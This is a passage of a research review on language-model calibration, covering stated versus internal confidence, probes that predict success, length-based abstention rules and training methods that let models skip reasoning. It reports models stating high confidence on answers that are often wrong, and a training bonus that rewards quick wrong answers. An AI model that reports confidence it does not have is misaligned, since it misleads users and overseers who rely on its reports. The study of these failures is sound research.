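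Kalai and colleagues also connect a model's errors to what its network design can compute. They consider an equal mix of right answers and random wrong ones, and define m as the lowest error rate that any network of that design can achieve when it tells them apart by the probabilities it gives them. For a question with C options and one right answer, they prove that the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) · m. If the question is which of five cups hides a ball, and no such network can tell right answers from wrong ones better than a coin toss, then m is one half and the model must be wrong at least 80% of the time, the same rate as blind guessing. The bound assumes that the model always picks an option, so the model could avoid these errors by declining to answer.

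The argument about grading is convincing as an account of incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two kinds of grading to compare them. The argument also explains only part of the behaviour. Right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to guess quickly instead of writing out its reasoning, because reasoning raises its chance of being correct. Guessing is the best strategy only when the model can't improve that chance, for example because the prompt demands an immediate answer.

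Training on human ratings may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review, notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings then rewards confident wording, whether or not the model has worked the problem out.

### When the probabilities are honest and the words are not

In the example of the ten digits, the model's probabilities reflected its uncertainty, since it gave the digit it wrote only a 12% chance. It can still write "The product is 26,911" because people usually state a product without hedging.

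We have good reason to expect a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to give probabilities that match how often it is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would improve the model's predictions, so training should already have lowered them, as long as the model can predict before answering how likely it is to give each answer.

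One study tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights on four sets of questions, measuring confidence by how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions often were not, and neither were base models that reasoned in writing first. The researchers expected the last result, because a model can't predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI's measurements, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

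Token probabilities can also be badly wrong, as they were when Qwen 2.5-32B miscounted lists of eleven items. That model was instruction-trained, so this doesn't contradict the results for base models, but it does show that models don't always give their guesses a low probability.

### What stated confidence tracks

When a model states its confidence after answering, the text does not include the token probabilities of its answer, although attention can still reach the internal vectors that produced them. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested how closely stated confidence is related to those probabilities. Four models answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning and stated how confident they were. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

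One way to judge a measure of confidence is to check how often it is higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. For a useless measure, this is 50% of the time. For token probabilities, it was 62% to 80%, depending on the model and the questions. It was only 53% to 65% when the models stated their confidence on a scale of verbal labels, and 51% to 68% when they stated it as a number.

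Stated confidence was much better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer. After Kumaran statistically removed what stated confidence had in common with the token probabilities, the remainder could barely separate right answers from wrong ones, but it still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 31B stated 100% confidence more than 98% of the time on a difficult set of questions, although fewer than half its answers were right. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also followed commitment to an answer more than correctness.

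Every model declined more often after wrong answers than after right ones, so the decisions were related to whether the answers were correct. But a model's stated confidence, such as 95%, seems to be a better guide to whether it will stand by the answer than to whether the answer is right.

Studies of small models suggest why. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified components that produce the stated confidence and found that they respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the problem as a readout failure, meaning that the model has internal information about whether it is right but little of it reaches the words. If so, better training could help the model express doubt that it already represents. Such training would not help when the model also gives its guess a high probability.

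Models' stated confidence also changes too little as problems get harder. In one set of tasks in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models were overconfident on the hardest version but underconfident on the easiest, where they stated 80.5% confidence and were right 92% of the time.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues wrote and kept private. A quarter of the questions concern objects moving in space, a quarter need precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest have answers that a model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

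The score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 each, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were close to 25% or above 80%.

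The Brier score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so a good score doesn't show that a model recognises its own errors. A model that is right 85% of the time and always states 100% confidence scores 0.15, which is better than the honest guesser's score.

More reasoning mostly helped. GPT-5 scored 0.141 (lower is better) at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Nearly all the models did well on the calculations, and their confidence on them was well calibrated. But the benchmark didn't require immediate answers, so we can't infer from these results how confident the same models would sound if they had to do the calculations in one pass.

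### Little evidence on one-pass calculations

Few studies measure calibration on one-pass arithmetic or on multi-step questions that models have to answer immediately. Nakkiran and colleagues come closest by studying short answers from base models, but most people use models with further training. Kumaran's four non-reasoning models answered immediately, but the questions were mostly tests of knowledge rather than calculations of increasing length.

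Other studies cover multi-step problems but let the model reason. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. Before it was trained to express doubt, the model stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models judge their answers better after solving a problem than before, especially in mathematics.

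Working through a problem doesn't always bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence and its accuracy on logic problems grew from 34 to 47 percentage points after it had worked through them.

Data are scarce partly because strong models make few mistakes on standard arithmetic tests. *DirEAG* (2026), a study of stated confidence in mathematics, used mid-sized open models partly because the newest ones might give too few wrong answers to analyse. Harder calculations done in one pass would produce plenty of wrong answers. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-397B failed on almost every expression with five to seven nested operations.

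## Can a model tell in advance that a problem is too long for it?

Qwen3.5-397B could have avoided many of its errors on nested arithmetic by declining every expression with five or more operations. It would only have had to recognise that its immediate answers to long expressions are usually wrong. Telling whether a particular answer is wrong is much harder, and for some problems no model can always do it in one pass.

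### A guess and its correctness

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the ball ends up under the first cup. Let g(x) be the answer the model gives in one pass on input x, and let c(x) be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Together, g(x) and c(x) determine the true answer, which is g(x) when c(x) = 1 and the opposite of g(x) when c(x) = 0.

Combining the model's guess with a judgment of whether it is right takes only a few gates, so if a forward pass could compute both, TC0 circuits could solve the problem. So if a problem is outside TC0, no forward pass can always determine whether the model's guess is right. This follows from the definitions, however the model was trained. The ball problem is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe.

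The simplest case is a model that always answers yes. Its guess takes no computation, but it is right exactly when the true answer is yes, so judging the guess is the same task as solving the problem. A second model that also has a fixed number of layers and has to respond at once can't judge the guess reliably either.

With the five cups, a model that could sort its good guesses from its bad ones even modestly well could be used to solve the problem. Suppose that, among long lists of random rearrangements, it could pick out one list in ten on which it names the ball's place correctly 30% of the time instead of 20%. You could disguise any list in many random ways, as described earlier, and shuffle the other four cups at the start so that wrong answers spread evenly. You could then keep only the disguises the model picked out, translate its answers back and take the most common one, which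 would almost always be right. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed number of layers can solve the problem this reliably at every length, so there must be lengths at which a model can do little better than report 20% confidence every time.

### Rules based on length

A model can still avoid wrong answers by being cautious. If its one-pass answers are always right for lists of up to K swaps, it can decline every longer list. This rule is easy to compute even if the problem is not, because a majority gate can test whether a list has more than K entries. The rule doesn't contradict the argument above, because it doesn't identify exactly which guesses are right. A blind guess would be right for one in five of the lists it declines.

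The model only needs a rough count of the steps. Models lose count of identical items at a median of 50, but a model that goes wrong after five swaps just has to recognize that a hundred swaps is far more than five.

The rule also rejects some long lists that are easy. If a list consists of a hundred swaps of the first and second cups, the ball ends where it began. If the fifth cup never moves, a TC0 circuit can follow the ball through any number of swaps. A model could learn exceptions like these but, by the argument above, it couldn't learn all of them.

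The model can also be calibrated. If it states 100% confidence on lists of up to K swaps and 20% on longer ones, its confidence will match its accuracy, because one in five of its answers on the longer lists will be right. It can do this without knowing anything about individual long lists except that they have more than K swaps.

A length rule works only if the model can measure the relevant length. In a list of swaps, every entry counts toward that length. But if a program mixes two chains of assignments, counting the lines that affect a given variable can take as much tracing as finding its value. The model can use the length of the whole program instead, but it will then decline more questions than necessary.

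### Answers that are easy to check

The argument about guesses works only when there are two possible answers. Suppose a model is asked to split 8,051 into two smaller factors and guesses 83 × 97. Multiplying them confirms the guess. A wrong product would rule out the guess without revealing the right factors, so an easy check doesn't make the factors easy to find. Multiplication is in TC0, but nobody knows how to factor large numbers with constant-depth circuits.

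The same goes for an assignment that is supposed to meet every condition in a 3-SAT problem. But if the model's answer is that no such assignment exists, no known check is short for every problem. In practice, a model often has to write an answer before checking it, and even then it may get the multiplication wrong.

### Costs that nobody knows

A length rule needs a value for K. For most problems, we can't derive K from the smallest number of steps required, because nobody knows that number. And no method can predict the running time of every program.

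The model only needs an estimate of where its own answers start to go wrong, which anyone can measure by testing it. Qwen3-8B began to make errors on Jin and colleagues' chains of assignments after three lines, so its K should be about three. Yet the same layers could handle far longer chains once the researchers had trained a small add-on. K therefore depends on the trained model as well as the problem, and further training can change it.

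### How researchers score predictions of success

Most studies of whether models can predict their own success measure how often a random right answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. Researchers call this measure AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and Kumaran used it to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. Ties count as half, so a coin toss has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect signal has an AUROC of 1.

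AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

A crude signal can also get a high AUROC when easy and hard questions are mixed. Suppose a model answers 50 short lists of swaps correctly and guesses on 50 long ones, getting ten right. A signal that only separates short lists from long ones then has an AUROC of 0.92, because five sixths of the right answers come from short lists and all the wrong ones come from long lists. Among the long lists alone, the signal scores 0.5, no better than chance. A high AUROC can therefore come entirely from length, topic or anything else that separates easy questions from hard ones.

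### Predicting success from the question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained Anthropic's models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from a model with 52 billion weights. They then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict how often the model's answers would be right. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions on other kinds of questions.

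| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Word problems from GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |

GSM8K is a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and neither version of the model had trained on it. The model could write out its reasoning for these problems, so the prediction was about whether it would succeed with a chain of thought. The high score on arithmetic is encouraging, but bigger numbers make harder sums, so the size of the numbers may explain much of it. The predictions were often badly calibrated on kinds of question missing from the training.

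Two further tests show that the prediction depended on more than the topic. For an obscure question about a rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put a relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt. For GSM8K problems, it generally rose as they showed the model more of a worked solution, and fell when they showed it solutions to unrelated problems. The prediction may depend on how much work remains, but it may also have risen because a longer extract from the solution is more likely to give away the answer.

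Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether a model's prediction reflected its own ability or just the question's general difficulty. They compared two 12-billion-weight models, trained on different texts, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model's average prediction was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer than on those only the other could. The predictions therefore seem to have mostly reflected general difficulty.

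### Probes that fail on mathematics

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for such a signal in models that had no special training to produce it. They recorded the internal vectors of six open models at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything. For each model, they averaged the vectors for trivia questions it went on to get right and for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is how far its vector lies along that direction.

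The trivia direction worked well on some other questions, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88 for naming the country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 for simple arithmetic, such as five plus two. A predictor that used only the wording of the question did no better than chance on the arithmetic, so the models' vectors contained information that was hard to get from the wording alone. But asking Llama 3.3 70B how confident it was worked even better on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.91.

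On GSM8K, the trivia direction was close to useless, scoring only 0.50 to 0.60. The models solved just 11% to 44% of these problems, far fewer than models of this kind usually solve with written reasoning, so they were probably answering almost immediately. If so, this is one of the few tests of advance confidence on multi-step problems that models answer in a single pass.

The result fits Lindsey and colleagues' finding that a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to whether a name is familiar. When some of Cencerrado and colleagues' models answered "I don't know", the questions scored very low on the trivia direction, so that direction seems to capture whether the model recognises a fact well enough to answer. A word problem about selling clips in April and May contains nothing unfamiliar, even if it takes many steps.

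Cencerrado and colleagues also trained directions on other sets of questions. These directions did reasonably well on new questions from the set they were trained on, but most had little in common with one another. The researchers suspect that some picked up features specific to one set instead of a general signal of correctness.

### Hard for people or hard for the model

Models represent how hard people find a problem. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 open models and compared the probes' predictions with difficulty ratings based on students' results in the AMC, a US school mathematics competition. The best probe's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.88, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For GSM8K, where the ratings came from the results of other language models, the best correlation was 0.58.

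The comparison is rough because those were different sets of problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fixed this by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems.

| Model | Difficulty for students | Model's own success rate | Own success, from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning effort | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
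| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A simple predictor that used only the words in a problem had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with how difficult students found it, so topic and vocabulary account for much of what the probes found about student difficulty. The probes predicted the model's own success clearly better than this predictor did, but they got worse as the model reasoned for longer.

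The same decline appeared when the probes predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would get a mathematics problem right by majority vote over five answers. Between low and high reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still scored 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a simple probe can't detect. The outcome may also become harder to predict from the question because more of it depends on what happens during the reasoning.

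Lugoloobi and colleagues used these imperfect predictions to send each problem to the model with the best balance of likely success and cost. This matched the accuracy of their best model on MATH, a set of competition problems, for about 30% of the price.

A few tokens of reasoning don't seem to change these results much. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be right from its internal state after four reasoning tokens. The model can hardly have made progress by then, so the probe must be relying mostly on information about the question. On hard problems, the model had to write more before its internal states differed between right and wrong attempts.

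Having the complete reasoning doesn't guarantee a good prediction either. For *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues collected 347,496 chains of thought from six open models. They trained more than ten kinds of predictor on some sets of questions and tested them on others, in fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. A separate network that read the text of the reasoning, rather than the models' internal vectors, had the best average AUROC, 0.672.

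### How long a model plans to reason

The clearest evidence of a signal about length comes from *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* by Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They trained simple probes to predict how many reasoning tokens a model would write for a problem, using only its internal vectors just before the reasoning began. On the MATH problems, the correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.84 for one model and above 0.8 for several others.

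The models also use this signal. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average vector for the easiest problems from the average for each harder level. The differences pointed in nearly the same direction at every level and were larger for harder problems. Adding a small vector in this direction to a model's vectors made the model less likely to write the token that ends its reasoning, so it reasoned for longer. Average accuracy on three sets of problems rose by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. Subtracting the vector shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy.

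But a model can write far more or far fewer tokens than it needs. In Shojaee and colleagues' experiments, models wrote less reasoning as size increased among the largest puzzles, so a perfect prediction of reasoning length would have been lower for some impossible puzzles than for easier ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

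The first word of a model's reasoning can also affect how much it writes. In *Beyond the Opening* (2026), a reasoning model wrote much more on GSM8K when its reasoning began with "Okay" or "Alright" than when it began with "To" or "First". The difference remained when the researchers forced each opening on the same questions. The questions needed the same computation either way, so part of the length was a matter of style.

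### Forecasts that reasoning hardly changes

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a small model that the company Eternis had trained to forecast news events. A probe on the model's internal vectors at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, predicted with an AUROC of about 0.76 whether the forecast would be right. The confidence the model stated after reasoning had the same AUROC.

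This early signal is probably weak evidence about long computations, because reasoning barely changed the forecasts. When the researchers made a larger model from the same family answer immediately, it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions, and written reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A probe can judge an answer early when the model has most of it before starting to reason.

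The signal may also depend on the news articles in the prompt. The small model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore do fairly well just by detecting whether an article seems to answer the question.

The researchers also tested probes on competition mathematics, where reasoning matters much more, and got AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.93. But those probes read the model's state after it had done the work, just before it wrote its final answer, so these results don't show that a model can predict its success in advance.

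### Asking models what they can do

A user can ask a model whether it expects to succeed, even without access to its internal vectors. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models this in three experiments. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the first, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers turned reasoning off, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. Newer models weren't generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

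In the second experiment, the researchers offered a model nine contracts in a row, each for one coding task, and it could accept or decline each one. It earned a dollar if it completed the task and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing.

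Claude improved mainly by declining more often, not by judging better which tasks it could do. A length rule with a low K is cautious in the same way. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated. The weakness was in those estimates, so a model that decides sensibly can still take on problems that are too long for it.

The third experiment used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs that take many steps, and asked models to estimate their chance of success again after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Models that could reason in writing were no better at predicting their success than those that couldn't, which surprised the researchers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result for reading comprehension, where better reasoning did not come with better estimates of a task's complexity.

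### Does confidence change what a model does?

A signal inside the model is useful only if it affects the model's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using factual multiple-choice questions that the models answered immediately.

Researchers first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 questions with no option to decline, and it got 63.7% right. They recorded the probability it assigned to each chosen answer and adjusted these confidence scores to match how often the answers were correct. When they allowed the model to decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions. It was about equally likely to answer or decline when its adjusted confidence from the first round had been 77%. Confidence predicted these decisions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding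 relevant information.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal vectors of Gemma 3 27B. Using only questions the model had answered correctly, they subtracted the average vector for low-confidence cases from the average for high-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model read new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and 7.0% when they raised it. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability between declining and the other options, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model required to answer.

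This is good evidence that a model can use an internal signal to decide whether to answer, even in one pass. However, the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the option to decline, so their vector may partly work by directly making the model more or less likely to decline. The signal also wasn't very accurate. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered only a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

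Kumaran and colleagues asked only factual questions, such as who received a certain award. If a model's confidence also fell whenever a calculation was unfinished, the same mechanism could make it decline to answer. We can't tell from their results whether confidence does fall in that case.

### An experiment to separate length from familiarity

The signals in these studies reflect more than a question's topic, since they respond to relevant articles in the prompt, and probes predict a model's success better than word counts do. But the evidence that they track the length of a computation is weak. The trivia signal failed on word problems, and the signal for reasoning length partly reflects habit. None of these studies varied the number of dependent steps while keeping the question's topic, vocabulary and length the same.

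Short programs like those Jin and colleagues used would make this possible. Suppose every program has 24 lines. The first line and one later line each set a variable to a fruit, and every other line copies the variable before it, as in B = K. The model has to say which fruit the last variable holds. The second fruit replaces the first, so the model only has to follow the copies after it. There are three copies to follow if the second fruit is on line 21, and 21 if it is on line 3. The two programs have the same length and look almost the same.

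The model would have to answer immediately, with either a fruit or a statement that it has not worked out the answer. In separate runs, it would state its confidence. Researchers should train any probe on other tasks, such as nested arithmetic, because a probe trained on these programs could simply learn where the second fruit is.

Two more changes would help identify the signal. The first is to replace the variable names and fruits with rare strings of the same number of tokens, which makes the program less familiar without making it longer. The second is to repeat the test on Qwen3-8B with Jin and colleagues' add-on, which lets the model answer the same question. The table shows how confidence should change in each case.

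| What confidence depends on | Second fruit moves from line 21 to line 3 | Rare strings replace the names | Model gets the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | No change | Falls | No change |
| Length of the prompt | No change | No change | No change |
| Number of dependent steps | Falls | No change | No change |
| The model's own limits | Falls | Falls only if accuracy does | Rises |

The add-on changes the vectors that a probe reads, so a probe trained on the original model might be inaccurate on the modified one. The model's stated confidence and how often it declines to answer are safer measures for comparing the model with and without the add-on.

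The researchers should also compare right and wrong answers among programs that require the model to follow the same number of copies. A model that only counts the lines after the second fruit could get a high AUROC over all the programs, but its AUROC would be 0.5 among those with 21 copies. Counting lines would still be enough for it to decline the long programs.

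## Can models learn to reason in writing or call a tool only when a problem needs it?

A model gains nothing from writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it names the capital of France, but it needs them to track a ball through a long list of swaps. A model that could tell such questions apart could save time and money on the easy ones without guessing on the hard ones. Developers call the chain of thought before the visible answer "thinking", and several now let the model decide when to do it.

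### When reasoning is worth its cost

Suppose a model is right with probability p0 if it answers at once and p1 if it reasons first. If a right answer is worth V and the reasoning costs c, reasoning pays when

(p1 − p0) · V > c,

so it has to raise accuracy by more than c/V.

GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so 5,000 tokens of reasoning cost five cents. If a right answer is worth a dollar, that reasoning must raise the chance of a right answer by at least five percentage points to justify its cost. A model that is right 98% of the time without reasoning can't gain that much, so it should answer at once. A model should reason if doing so raises its chance of finding the ball from 20% to 90%. If a wrong answer also does $4 of damage, the required gain drops to one point, and even a question the model gets right 98% of the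 time may be worth some reasoning.

The model therefore has to estimate both probabilities. When p0 is high, the gain must be small, because it can't exceed 1 − p0. But the gain can also be small when p0 is low. For example, no amount of reasoning will reveal how a stranger's coin landed.

### Learning to skip the reasoning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, taught this choice to two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, that normally reason before every answer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method has four steps:

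1. Before training, the original model answers each of about 40,000 mathematics problems 16 times, which gives its usual accuracy on each problem.
2. During training, the model answers each problem another 16 times. Its first token is either a marker that ends the reasoning immediately or an ordinary opening word such as "Alright". The researchers force each choice on half the attempts, because the original model would almost never skip its reasoning.
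3. An attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, plus a bonus δ if it skipped the reasoning, minus the original model's usual accuracy.
4. Training raises the probability of high-scoring attempts, including their first token.

Training makes skipping more likely on a problem only if the accuracy without reasoning, plus the bonus δ, is higher than both the accuracy with reasoning and the original model's accuracy. The bonus therefore corresponds to c/V, and in the main runs it was 0.05, or five percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time with reasoning and 88% without, training favours skipping, but if the accuracy without reasoning is only 80%, training favours reasoning. With eight attempts of each kind, one more right answer changes the measured accuracy by 12.5 points, so the model can learn a five-point threshold only by generalising across many similar problems.

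Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model differently. They first used pairs of replies from two other models to teach it to write a short or a long reply depending on a control token at the start. The model then chose the control token itself during reinforcement learning. A correct short reply scored 1, a correct long reply scored slightly less (1 − γ), and a wrong reply scored −1. If p0 and p1 are the probabilities that a short and a long reply are correct, their expected scores are 2·p0 − 1 and (2 − γ)·p1 − 1. The short reply therefore has the higher expected score when p0 is greater than (1 − γ/2)·p1.

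The table shows results on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition for strong US high-school students. Each arrow goes from the result for the original model, which always reasons, to the result for the trained model.

| Method | Test | Accuracy | Average tokens | Replies without long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, 7B | GSM8K | 87.9% → 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
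| | MATH | 90.2% → 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| | AIME | 53.5% → 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |
| AdaptThink, 1.5B | GSM8K | 79.0% → 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 86.9% |
| | MATH | 80.6% → 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8% |
| | AIME | 29.4% → 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4% |
| Thinkless, 1.5B | GSM8K | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 | 86.7% |
| | MATH | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 48.4% |
| | AIME | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 | 0% |

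Both methods save a lot of tokens, but not all of the savings come from better decisions about when to reason. The Thinkless model reasoned at length on every AIME problem, so its 61% saving there came entirely from shorter reasoning. The accuracy gains also come partly from the extra training. Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with a simple length penalty, which never led it to skip its reasoning, and its accuracy still rose by 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for AdaptThink. The penalty shortened replies by 25%, while AdaptThink shortened them by 53%.

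When these models skip the long reasoning, they still write out their working in the visible solution rather than answering in one pass. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 283 tokens on GSM8K problems and 1,929 on AIME problems in these replies. So the models learned to choose between short and long working, which is easier and safer than choosing whether to write any working at all.

The size of the bonus matters most on hard problems. When the bonus was raised from 0 to 0.1, the share of AIME problems on which the smaller AdaptThink model skipped its reasoning rose from 0.2% to 83.5%, and its overall accuracy on AIME fell from 34.8% to 26.7%.

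The two scoring rules also treat nearly hopeless problems differently. Suppose a model solves a problem 4% of the time with long reasoning and never without it. AdaptThink favours skipping the reasoning, because its bonus for skipping is equivalent to five percentage points of accuracy. Thinkless still favours reasoning, because a right answer scores nearly two points more than a wrong one. This may partly explain why the AdaptThink model skipped its reasoning on 40% of AIME problems and the Thinkless model on none. AdaptThink gives the bonus even if the model fails either way, so it rewards a quick wrong answer. Neither method gives the model credit for declining to answer.

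### When the choice collapses

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to make the same choice every time. When Fang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, a standard method, it almost stopped writing long replies within 120 updates. GRPO averages the training signal over all the tokens in a reply, so the control token, which selects a long or short reply, gets a tenth as much signal from a 5,000-token reply as from a 500-token one. Short replies therefore had far more influence on the choice.

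Thinkless avoids this by giving the control token a fixed weight regardless of the reply's length. The share of long replies rose at first because they were more accurate, then fell as the short ones improved. If the weight was too high, the model assigned problems to long reasoning before it had learned to solve them briefly.

The problem persisted in 2026. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports that a model trained with plain GRPO soon skipped its reasoning on every question, even complex ones. The paper also treats the token that makes the choice separately from the other tokens. *ADaPT* (2026) attributes this problem to rewards based on the length of the whole reply, which create a conflict between learning to reason at length and learning to answer briefly. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skips its reasoning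 on up to 77.6% of the MATH problems and reasons more often on AIME. The model was more accurate when it skipped. The paper takes this as a sign that the model chose well, but any rule that skips reasoning on easy problems and uses it on hard ones would give the same result.

Another option is to use a separate model as a router. Fang and colleagues had a model with seven billion weights judge each problem's difficulty and send it to either a reasoning model or a standard one. On GSM8K, this did slightly better than Thinkless, with 85.9% accuracy and 563 tokens. On AIME, the router sent fewer than half of the problems to the reasoning model, and accuracy was 16.7%, compared with 28.0% when the reasoning model handled everything. A router can identify problems that look hard, but it has no direct information about where the model that answers them starts to fail.

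The navigation model in *HiRO-Nav* (2026) reasons only when its probabilities are spread over several possible next actions. This works when the probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, but it would miss confident errors like Qwen 2.5-32B's miscounts.

Feedback from the environment, such as a rejected action, is a more reliable sign that a model needs to reason further, but a model gets no such rejection when it multiplies or counts incorrectly. In *When Should Agents Think?* (2026), a model in a simulated laboratory had to make violet paint from red and blue. It reasoned about the plan and tried to pick up the liquid, but the simulator rejected the action. The model briefly revised its plan, poured the red paint into a cup instead, and did the rest without further reasoning.

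### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model could output its chance of success, and a simple rule could use that to determine whether it reasons in writing or calls a tool, instead of the model learning the choice directly. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion weights to output their confidence before reasoning and again after answering.

The two statements have different targets. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its stated confidence before each attempt should be 75%. Its stated confidence after the attempt should be 100% if the answer was right and 0% if it was wrong. The model loses reward in proportion to the squared distance between each stated confidence and its target, and it earns a separate reward for a right answer.

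At first, the confidence the models gave before attempting a problem narrowed to a few values. All attempts at a problem share the same target for this confidence, so the part of the reward that trained it varied little between attempts, and the other parts outweighed it. Finlay and colleagues therefore used only this part of the reward for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger one.

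The table gives results on 1,000 mathematics problems. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The CALIBER figures are for the confidence stated after answering.

| Training | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
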